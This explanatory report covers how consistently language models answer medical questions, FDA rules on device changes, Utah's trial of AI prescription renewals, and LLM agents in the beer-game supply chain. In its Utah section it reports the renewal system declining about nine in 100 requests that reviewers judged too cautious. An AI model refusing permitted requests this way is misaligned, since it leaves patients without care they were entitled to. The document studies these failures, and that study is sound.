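*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three commercial models on 150 questions about respiratory problems. Each model answered every question twice, and reviewers judged whether the two answers gave the same medical advice.

| Result over 150 pairs of answers | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
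|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically consistent | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |
| Contradictory recommendations | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Major difference in urgency | 2 | 5 | 8 |

With only two answers per question, the test can miss a good deal of variation.

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* reports steadier results for a narrower task. Eight model configurations each diagnosed 192 short case descriptions, once at temperature zero and once at 0.1. The diagnosis matched in 97.5% of the 1,536 pairs. A diagnosis is easier to repeat than a page of advice because a second answer has fewer ways to differ.

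The third test also measured accuracy. In *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers*, ChatGPT and DeepSeek answered three sets of examination questions three times each and got between 71% and 97% right, depending on the model, the set and the run. The study reports high agreement throughout, but the figure of 0.953 for DeepSeek on a set of quizzes, on a scale where 1 is perfect, is too high. DeepSeek's score on that set rose from 71.4% to 85.7% between the first two runs, so at least one answer in seven changed from wrong to right.

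### Agents that order different treatment

A model that can file orders in a hospital's record system raises a more serious problem. Utah is already testing a system that renews prescriptions. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) reran clinical agents on 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a simulated record system in which an agent can record an observation, request a test or prescribe a drug. Two small open models did every task five times at each of two temperatures, for 1,000 runs in total. The table counts the tasks in which the agent filed an order in at least one run.

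| | Qwen3-4B at 0.05 | Qwen3-4B at 0.7 | Llama 3.1 8B at 0.05 | Llama 3.1 8B at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| An order in some runs, none in others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Different code, value or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Average success rate, all 50 tasks | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |

The benchmark's pass-or-fail scores hid much of this variation. In 22 of the 43 tasks in the last column, Llama failed all five times but filed different orders. A hospital that looked only at the scores would see consistent failure, even though one run might omit a test and another might order the wrong one.

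The study also found a flaw in the test environment, MedAgentBench, which never carries out an order. It checks that the request is readable and reports to the agent that the order succeeded. When the researchers sent such requests to the record server itself, it rejected some that had gone to the wrong address. An agent's log would list those orders as filed, so an auditor would need the server's record to discover that the patient never got the ordered test.

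These rates are weak evidence about the best current models. Both models had fewer than ten billion parameters, were compressed to run on modest hardware, and failed most of the tasks. A revised version of the benchmark's agent, built on GPT-4.1, succeeded on 91%. Bellibatlu and colleagues claim only that such differences exist and that a score can hide them. They avoided temperature zero because their local setup repeated every run exactly at that setting. This suggests that a hospital running its own small model could remove the variation, although the model would still fail tasks.

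### Repeated, reworded or updated

A model's answer about the same patient can change when the hospital sends the identical prompt again, when someone describes the patient in other words, or when the provider replaces the model. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) suggests repeated runs to deal with variation on identical prompts and a locked model version to deal with replacement. On rewording, it notes only that the phrasing of a prompt can affect performance.

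*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, a 2025 preprint by Shyr, Ren and colleagues, measured how closely a model's answers agree between runs of the same prompt (repeatability) and between different prompts (reproducibility). The researchers gave three models 518 questions based on the American medical licensing examination and 90 real cases of rare disease. They wrote five prompts, each asking for a different style of reasoning, and ran each question and case 100 times per model and prompt at temperature 0.5. To score agreement, they converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists.

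The two scores can't show which change matters more. For the reproducibility score, the researchers first averaged the 100 answers to each prompt, which removes most of the random variation. A model could therefore look steadier under five different prompts than under one.

The largest measured change comes from repeating an identical prompt. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of models that advise on cancer treatment, cites a study of 362 breast cancer patients in which only 32% of ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent. But it also cites a study of head and neck cancer in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. "Fully consistent" is a stricter test than the one in the respiratory study, where 6% to 15% of pairs failed.

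Researchers have measured the effect of rewording less, but it could matter more for a particular patient. The neonatal study included a question about how much fluid should follow a dose of epinephrine. DeepSeek answered it incorrectly in all three English runs and correctly in all three Chinese runs. ChatGPT was right every time in English but wrong in two of three runs in Chinese. A hospital that tested DeepSeek by repeating this question in one language would have found no variation.

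The best figure for the effect of a version change comes from finance, where Han found that later releases of Claude Opus changed the usual verdict in about 9% of cases. Medical researchers have trouble measuring this effect because providers withdraw old models. The eating disorder study used ten configurations but compared temperatures for only eight, because the provider had retired the two dated Claude versions before the researchers could rerun them.

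### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement can flatter a model that nearly always gives the same answer. Many medical studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching pairs, and pₑ is the share that would match if the two rounds were unrelated but each kept its own mix of answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance.

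In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT answered 30 questions twice. Reviewers' judgments of whether its answer was clinically acceptable matched for 27 of the 30 questions (90%), with a kappa of 0.71. The counts below are invented but give the same percentage and kappa.

| | Second answer acceptable | Second answer unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First answer acceptable | 22 | 1 |
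| First answer unacceptable | 2 | 5 |

The first round has 23 acceptable answers out of 30 and the second has 24. By chance, both answers would be acceptable in 23/30 × 24/30 of pairs and both unacceptable in 7/30 × 6/30, so the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) is 0.66. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or 0.71.

If the five pairs of unacceptable answers were in the top left cell instead, the rounds would still agree in 27 of 30 pairs, but pₑ would rise to 0.904 and kappa would fall to about −0.05. The agreement rate and kappa would both be correct, but nearly all the answers would be acceptable, so the test would contain too few unacceptable ones to show whether the model repeats them. The same problem arose in the eating disorder study, where one configuration agreed with itself in 95.8% of pairs but had a low kappa because it favoured a few diagnoses. A hospital should ask for the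 agreement rate, kappa and the interval around kappa. With only 30 pairs, the interval for ChatGPT ran from 0.30 to 1.00.

### The same wrong answer every time

As with the bank agents, neither statistic measures whether the answers are right. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), a preprint, tested 13 models three times each on 1,273 questions. Luna Decisions never changed an answer and scored 89.08% in every run, so it gave the same wrong answer three times to 139 questions. Jev, the model that Khatchadourian used as a gate in the simulated bank, changed its answer on 24 questions and was only about one percentage point less accurate.

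Weaker models can be just as consistent. *Artificial Intelligence in Plastic Surgery Education* reports a kappa of 1.00 for Falcon H1, whose accuracy was poor, and warns that students may mistake this consistency for certainty. Shyr and colleagues found that neither of their measures correlated with diagnostic accuracy.

Even so, disagreement between runs can help a hospital decide which cases need a doctor. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* scored how closely an agent's repeated diagnoses of the same case matched, and let the agent handle a case alone only if the score was at least 0.90.

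| Runs per case | Cases the agent kept | Correct among those | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.7% | 97.5% | 7 |
| 5 | 49.4% | 98.9% | 3 |
| 10 | 46.3% | 99.6% | 1 |

More runs caught more errors, but doctors still had to see about half of the patients. The threshold also depends on the software that compares the diagnoses. At 0.85, the agent kept 74% of cases with one comparison method and 63% with another, but it was no more accurate on the cases it kept with the first method. A hospital would have to set the threshold using its own cases.

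### How much doctors vary

Two doctors often disagree about one patient, so a fair judgment of a model needs a human comparison. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a preprint, gave a panel of 25 physicians cases that reveal how a doctor weighs competing values. It measured disagreement by entropy, which for a choice between two options is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

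where p is the share who choose the first option. Entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the panel splits evenly. The median was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. The researchers also queried twelve models ten times per case at temperature 1.0. For eleven of them, the median entropy was zero.

*Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction* also found more agreement between runs of GPT-4o than between people when both extracted information from veterinary records. The average kappa between two runs of the model was 0.98 at temperature zero and 0.93 at temperature 1, compared with 0.80 between two people.

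Both comparisons measure how often one model agrees with itself but how often several people agree with each other, which favours the model. A closer comparison to rerunning a model would be one doctor judging the same case again months later. Pathologists and radiologists are known to change some of their diagnoses when they reread their own old slides and scans, but neither study measured this.

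Doctors can also disagree without either being wrong. When a treatment would prolong a patient's life but cause more pain, two good doctors may give different advice. A model that always gives the same one of those answers is consistent, but the patient won't learn from it that the other choice is also reasonable. The researchers found no sign that models' answers varied more on the cases where the physicians disagreed.

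### Whether software should meet a stricter standard

Some people argue that software should have to be more reliable than a doctor because its errors recur. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same symptoms, and the 18 physicians in the majority are right. If each patient sees a random member of the panel, about 280 get the wrong advice. A model that always gives the same answer gives wrong advice to all 1,000 or to none. A second doctor may catch the first one's mistake, but asking the same model again probably won't.

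There are two good arguments against a stricter standard. A hospital can find a recurring error by testing the tool before it reaches patients, and one correction then protects everyone, whereas correcting 25 physicians is much harder. A stricter standard would also delay approval of a better tool, and patients would remain exposed to the doctors' 280 mistakes in the meantime.

Which side is right depends on whether testing would find the error. It probably would for common symptoms, but may not for a rare combination that no test set contains. The argument therefore supports wide testing before release and close monitoring afterwards, especially for a model that many hospitals share. It doesn't support requiring identical answers, because making a model perfectly repeatable turns an occasional error into one that reaches every patient with the same symptoms.

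### How the FDA handles changes to a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does not require a generative model to give the same answer every time. In a summary of its approach, the agency acknowledges that such products "can be intended to provide variable outputs for the same inputs". According to Shyr and colleagues, the FDA's draft guidance on AI in medical software recommends that manufacturers measure repeatability and reproducibility.

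The FDA has more detailed rules for changes of version. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission before it makes a significant change to an authorised device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can avoid this by describing future changes in its original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. A plan has three parts, which the examples illustrate for an invented tool that sorts patients by urgency:

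- Description of modifications: the manufacturer will retrain the model once a year on new patient records.
- Modification protocol: before each release, the new version must sort 2,000 stored cases five times each, and must miss no more emergencies than the old version.
- Impact assessment: retraining may improve the average but make the tool worse for some patients, so the manufacturer will check results for each age group separately.

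The FDA does not prescribe these figures. If a retrained version fails the manufacturer's own test, the plan does not cover its release.

The plan needs a title and a version number, according to a RAPS (2024) report on an earlier edition of the guidance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the other records, including a table that links each planned change to its tests, and release notes and a version history for users. An investigator could use these records to establish which version sorted a patient on a given day and what tests it had passed. She would still need the hospital's log to learn what the tool recommended.

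This arrangement suits a manufacturer that controls its own model. A manufacturer that rents a language model may have to replace it when the provider withdraws it, and can hardly describe the replacement in advance. The FDA recognises this problem, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper covers variable outputs and changes to models, prompts and document retrieval. It sets no new requirements, but raises the possibility of evaluating such devices somewhat as medicine evaluates clinicians, through tests of competence followed by evidence from clinical use.

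### Decision support that is not a device

Much of the software that advises doctors needs no such plan, because American law does not count it as a device. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), whose current version dates from 29 January, software must meet four criteria to fall outside the definition:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces and continuous glucose readings.
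2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results, patient records and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgment.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation herself, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

A program that gives a doctor a ranked list of arthritis treatments can meet all four criteria. One that gives a single directive fails the third, but the FDA says it will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, it does not intend to regulate a program that recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions.

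Software can come back under the rules if its predictions are urgent. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can be exempt, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is regulated because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the prediction. Software that advises patients directly also remains a device. An agent that filed its own orders would probably fail the third criterion, since it would act in place of the doctor.

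None of the four criteria concerns repeatability. A language model that recommends one antibiotic on Monday and another on Tuesday for the same patient can therefore stay outside the device rules, and its maker can replace the model without an FDA-authorised plan. The FDA relies on the doctor to catch bad advice, and recommends that the software show her its sources, its validation results and any missing patient data. These can help her judge whether Monday's recommendation is sound, but she cannot tell from one answer that a second run would have given another.

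## Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether an AI system can decide whether to renew prescriptions in place of a doctor. The company Doctronic runs the system, and the state has agreed not to enforce some licensing laws against the company during the trial. For now a doctor approves every renewal, but the plan is to remove that check in stages.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the trial's terms. The parties signed the twelve-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The state announced the trial on 6 January 2026, but Fortune (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* report that it began in December. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*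 (2026), neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah can waive only its own law, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

### Which prescriptions the system may renew

The agreement lists 192 medicines, including common drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, depression and contraception. The system may renew a prescription from a licensed clinician for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new treatment or change a dose.

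The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists four exclusions: controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds, because the list in the agreement includes the diabetes drug metformin, although the memorandum names a blood test of kidney function as relevant to renewing it.

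### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a man in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. The table shows the steps in his renewal request, based on the agreement, Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* and Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026).

| Step | What happens | Fixed rule or model's judgment | What stops it or brings in a doctor |
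|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | He confirms that he is in Utah, names the drug and chooses a pharmacy | Fixed: the drug must be on the list | A drug that is not on the list |
| 2. Identity | He uploads his ID and a selfie, then pays $4 | Fixed requirement; software compares the images | No match: he gets an address for technical support |
| 3. Label | He photographs the bottle, and software reads his name, the drug and the dose | Image recognition, then a comparison of names | An unreadable label: technical support again |
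| 4. Pharmacy records | The system queries Surescripts, a national prescription network | Database lookup | A newer prescription with another dose: doctor |
| 5. Interview | The system asks about side effects, new illnesses, other drugs and allergies | Language model, most likely | He can ask for a doctor at any point |
| 6. Safety screen | The system checks for interactions and allergies in a commercial drug database | Database lookup, based partly on his answers | Any warning: doctor |
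| 7. Decision | The system applies clinical guidelines | Not disclosed; probably a language model, at least in part | A complex case or conflicting information: doctor |
| 8. Approval | A doctor reviews the renewal | Human judgment, during the first phase | The doctor refuses or wants more information |
| 9. Pharmacy | The pharmacist receives a prescription marked as coming from an AI system | Fixed | The pharmacist has doubts: doctor |

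Two runs are most likely to differ at the fifth and seventh steps. Lisinopril can cause a dry cough. If the man mentions that he has been coughing since spring, the system has to judge whether this is a side effect or a lingering cold. If the cough never comes up in the interview, the drug database lookup in the sixth step cannot detect it. The lookup is deterministic, but its results can still differ between runs because part of its input comes from the interview.

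Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, describes a "multi-agent AI system" but does not name the language model or its settings. The agreement does not require the system to give the same patient the same answer twice, and none of its performance measures tests this.

### The evidence before and after the launch

Before the launch, Doctronic offered the state a comparison of its system with clinicians on 500 urgent-care video visits. The system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was compatible with the clinician's in 99.2% (496 cases). When the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the system's 36.1% of the time. The comparison comes from *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a paper by Hayat and colleagues, including both of Doctronic's founders.

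Even if these figures are accurate, they are weak evidence of how the system would perform on renewals. In urgent care, the clinician has to diagnose a new complaint. In a renewal, someone has already made the diagnosis, and the danger is that something has changed since. The proposal cites no test of the system on renewals.

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. As Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports, the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. Per 100 requests, the published percentages work out roughly as follows:

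- The system recommended renewal in 72 cases. The first doctor agreed in about 66 of them and wanted more information in the other six or seven.
- A second doctor looked at those six or seven and accepted the renewal in about four. In about two cases, neither doctor accepted it.
- The system declined to recommend renewal in 28 cases. The reviewers thought this was right in about 19 and too cautious in about nine.

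Reports of the trial often include the second doctor's verdicts, which raises the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), which calls the results "very reasonable", does this. The higher figure counts a renewal as sound if either doctor accepted it. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this review could raise the rate but not lower it. The state's explanation, that doctors also disagree with each other, is reasonable, but measuring that disagreement would require the second doctor to review some of the accepted renewals too.

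The reviewers also judged each case from the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask the man about his cough, a doctor reading the interview might approve the renewal, which would count as agreement with the system. An independent check would need a doctor to interview some of the patients again. The state has begun an independent review.

### What a few hundred cases can show about rare harms

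The agreement sets the first phase at 250 patients. Suppose doctors check one renewal for each and find no dangerous error. This does not mean that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Renewals checked without a dangerous error | 95% interval for the true rate | Upper limit |
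|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 to 1.2% | 1 in 84 |
| 1,250 | 0 to 0.24% | 1 in 418 |
| 3,000 | 0 to 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0 to 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

If one recommendation in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 78% chance of finding none in 250 cases, but about 100 in 100,000 renewals would be dangerous. The 250 patients also have to cover 192 drugs, little more than one patient per drug, so an error that affects only people on a particular blood thinner could easily not appear.

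Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement covers nine classes, so this would mean up to 2,250 reviews and an upper limit of about 1 in 750 for the whole list. However, the signed agreement mentions only the first 250 patients.

These limits are optimistic, because they assume that later patients resemble the early ones and that the reviewers recognise every error. They also require counting dangerous recommendations rather than injured patients. On its page about the trial, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. But during that time a doctor reviewed the system's recommendations before they reached the pharmacy, so this result reflects the system and the doctor together. The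 office also reported that where the system and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most, which is more informative about the system itself.

A deterministic system would let the company rerun a case after an error was found and confirm that a correction worked, but it would not change this arithmetic.

### Safeguards and liability

Most of the trial's safeguards depend on people and records.

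| Safeguard | Terms | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| List of drugs | The system may renew nothing else | A deterministic rule |
| Phase one | A doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy | Oversight |
| Phase two | A doctor reviews each renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards | Oversight and records |
| Phase three | Doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals every month | Oversight and records |
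| Automated monitoring | A language model reviews every conversation | A second model's judgment |
| Log | The system records every decision point | Records |
| Reports to the state | Monthly figures on approvals, refusals and agreement with doctors; also complaints and known harms | Records |
| Insurance and liability | The company has malpractice insurance, and patients can still sue | Legal responsibility |

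The later phases depend on how quickly doctors would notice a problem. Suppose the system renews 10,000 prescriptions a month in phase three and ten of them are dangerous. A random 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time, and a 5% sample about 60% of the time. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will also sample 10% of cases in phase two, which would be a much weaker check than the full review in the agreement.

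Doctronic promises to log every decision point, but the agreement does not specify what an entry must contain, whether it must include the model version, or how long the company must keep it. The agreement also exempts the AI system from Utah's requirement that other telehealth providers keep medical records and make them available to the patient. Someone harmed by a renewal may therefore depend on the company's own log to find out what happened.

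The agreement also lacks a rule for changes to the model. Doctronic plans to feed clinical outcomes back into the system's training, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. This could spare the nine patients in 100 whom the system sent to a doctor unnecessarily, but it could approve requests from some of the 19 who needed one. The agreement does not require Doctronic to return to phase one after such a change, whereas an FDA-authorised change plan for a medical device would specify the tests a new version must pass.

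Responsibility for a mistake lies mainly with Doctronic. Each prescription carries a doctor's name, but the state will not discipline a doctor who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, notes that the state also agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company if it keeps to the contract. Patients can still sue. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Doctronic's malpractice insurance holds the system to the same standard as a doctor.

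The state found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to claim more than $200. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewal decisions.

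### Objections and replies

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a doctor has to check whether the drug still works and the dose is still right. Without that check, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

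The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argues that the programme already meets the standard of care because a doctor reviews every renewal. It adds that several medical professionals examined the plan before launch and that the state can change or cancel the programme if it misses its safety benchmarks. Those reviews are a good reason not to suspend phase one, but they do not answer the board's objection to the later phases, when doctors would review renewals only after patients had the drug, or not at all.

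A more specific objection is that the system may lack relevant medical information. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it does not reliably show blood tests, new diagnoses or a hospital's advice to stop taking a drug. If a hospital told the man last week to stop his lisinopril because of kidney trouble, the pharmacy records might still list the prescription as active, so he would have to mention the change himself.

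The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts in its memorandum that the information in health records matters most in chronic illness, which is what the trial covers, but it decided against making the records compulsory. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline. A strict requirement could exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate. The office also notes that Utah pharmacists may already give emergency refills without seeing a full health record. That comparison is weak, as the office partly concedes, because a pharmacist speaks to the patient in person and may know them. An emergency refill also covers a single gap, while Doctronic can renew a prescription for 90 days more than once.

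The memorandum also proposed tighter rules for drugs that had worried doctors and pharmacists. It recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. Before renewing any of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the system would have to ask a set list of questions about bleeding, planned operations and other risks. It would refer the patient to a doctor if any answer was "yes". This would replace some of the system's judgment with a fixed rule, although the rule would still depend on the patient's answers.

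An outside company's security test found potential weaknesses when users deliberately try to misuse the system. The state replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. The hard stops protect against deliberate deception for the most dangerous drugs, because a fixed exclusion applies whatever a user tells the model, but the claim about typical users does not address such deception.

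National bodies have objected too. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, said that using AI without a doctor's input poses serious risks. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the licensing board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. No published result supports Oskowitz's claim that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", and the trial has not yet compared patients' outcomes under the system with those under ordinary care.

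### The programme in late 2026

In October 2026, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Early headlines about prescriptions with "no doctor required" therefore described a plan that had not yet been carried out. The agreement's first twelve months ended on 24 October, but it could be extended once, by up to a year. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme and dropped two drugs from the list, but did not mention an extension.

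Utah has approved more trials. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one in which another company, August AI, will renew prescriptions under a similar arrangement. Doctors will at first review each renewal before it is issued, then move in stages to reviewing renewals afterward. August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. A third company, Nolla Health, lets its software choose a first prescription for acne from eight creams and gels. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its trial, and the board will select a physician to oversee the reviews.

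## Ordering agents in a simulated supply chain

An ordering agent's error can spread through a supply chain because one firm's order is the next firm's demand, whereas an error in one of Utah's renewals affects only one patient. If a shop's agent orders too much beer, the supplier's agent may treat this as a rise in sales and order even more. Researchers have studied this problem with the beer game, a classroom exercise in which language models can replace the human players.

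### How the game works

Jay Forrester of MIT developed the beer game in the late 1950s, and according to MIT Technology Review's *The Beer Game* (2013), new business students there still played it with pen, paper and poker chips half a century later. The players run four firms in a supply line: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, customers buy beer from the retailer. The retailer, wholesaler and distributor each decide how much to order from the next firm up the line, and the factory decides how much to brew. Players see only their own firm's stock, its unfilled orders and the latest order it received. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive.

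In the standard version, customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Although demand changes only once, the players usually get into serious trouble. The retailer runs short and orders a little extra. The wholesaler takes the larger order for a lasting rise in demand and adds some more. Because the beer is slow to arrive, players often order again to cover a shortage that earlier orders would have fixed. When all the deliveries come in, the firms have far more beer than they can sell.

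This growth in the swings from one firm to the next is called the bullwhip effect. Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, trace the name to executives at Procter & Gamble, who noticed the effect in sales of nappies. Customers bought nappies at a fairly steady rate, but retailers' orders fluctuated, and wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated more.

### Agents against student teams

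In 2025, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues reported in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* that language models could run such a chain without people, "at least in the lab". Four copies of one model played the four firms. Every week, each copy received a description of its costs, stock, unfilled orders and latest incoming order, and replied with how many cases to order. Holding a case in stock cost $0.50 a week, and owing one to a customer cost $1.

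The group's technical paper, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), reports 30 runs of each set-up. It compares the total cost for all four firms with that of student teams at Georgia Tech. The table shows 20-week games. The students' standard deviation comes from the eleven team results the paper lists.

| Players | Average cost | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of average |
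|---|---|---|---|
| Student teams | $3,207 | $2,976 | 93% |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $906 | 42% |
| GPT-5 mini with a spending limit | $1,608 | $631 | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $956 | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with a spending limit | $1,235 | $454 | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $891 | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini with a spending limit | $4,351 | $243 | 6% |

GPT-4o mini had the smallest relative spread and by far the highest costs. As with the bank and medical models, a firm that chose the most consistent model would have picked the worst performer. Relative spread also overstates GPT-4o mini's consistency, because without a limit its costs varied by almost as many dollars as GPT-5 mini's.

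GPT-5 mini's average cost was 33% below the students' average, but seven of the eleven student teams had lower costs than the model's average. The median team's cost was $1,735, while four teams with costs between $4,700 and $8,800 raised the students' average. The researchers excluded a twelfth team, with costs of $208,920, as an anomaly. Including it would have raised the students' average to about $20,350 and made the agents look better by comparison.

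Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, a very small model, had the lowest costs. It averaged $728 on its own and $652 with a spending limit and data on customer demand, about 80% below the students. This result fits poorly with the paper's advice to choose a model for its reasoning ability. Microsoft's Phi-4 and one version of DeepSeek-R1 broke the basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

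### Prompts, shared data and spending limits

Long and colleagues tried several ways to improve the results without retraining a model. The simplest was to give each agent a fixed budget, so an agent that ran out of beer could not respond with an enormous order. This cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and by about 40% for the other two models in the table.

The researchers also added a central coordinator, which had data from the whole chain and passed on selected information but made no decisions. When it sent every agent the amount customers had bought that week, costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its volatility lowered GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%. The newer models did worse with this extra information than with the current week's figure alone.

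Changing the prompt had less predictable effects. Telling the models to minimise a weighted average of the costs of stock and unfilled orders, instead of total costs, cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44% but raised the small Qwen model's by 70%. The paper calls the effect on more advanced models negligible, but its figures show costs rising by 22% for GPT-5 mini and falling by 15% for Llama 4 Maverick. Boussioux, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic Iterative Reasoning*, report that a more elaborate method, in which people guide the model towards a better way of reasoning, reduced the older GPT-4o's costs and the variability of its orders, especially for the distributor and the manufacturer.

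The studies differ on whether sharing stock levels makes orders steadier. Long and colleagues found that sharing them did little good and often made the bullwhip effect worse. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found that it made orders steadier with all four models they tested: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), Llama and Qwen agents mostly failed to use the information. With GPT-4, sharing made the retailer's and wholesaler's orders steadier but the distributor's and factory's much more erratic. The games differed too, since Jiang and colleagues drew customer demand at random each week. A company therefore can't assume that giving its agents more data will make their orders steadier, and would have to test each type of data on its own model.

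### The runs that averages hide

Long and colleagues also ran 25-week games and reported the worst of the 30 runs. The spending-limit figures below are calculated from the percentage reductions in the paper.

| Model | Average cost | Deviation as share of average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
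| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B trained on the game | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

GPT-5 mini's worst run cost the four firms an average of $86 each per week over 25 weeks. Customers were buying eight cases of beer a week. At the retailer's rates, $86 a week would pay for keeping 173 unsold cases in each firm's warehouse, or for owing customers 86 cases, throughout the game.

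A test of 30 runs can also miss a rarer catastrophe. By the same calculation as for Utah's renewals, 30 runs without a catastrophe are compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%. At that rate, a company using such agents for several hundred products would expect a catastrophe in dozens of them.

Jiang and colleagues' results show that a few bad games can pull the average far from the typical case. They ran each set-up 32 times over 20 weeks, with and without shared stock levels, and measured the variance of the orders. For comparison, they list two earlier experiments with people. Customer demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, with a variance of 6.7.

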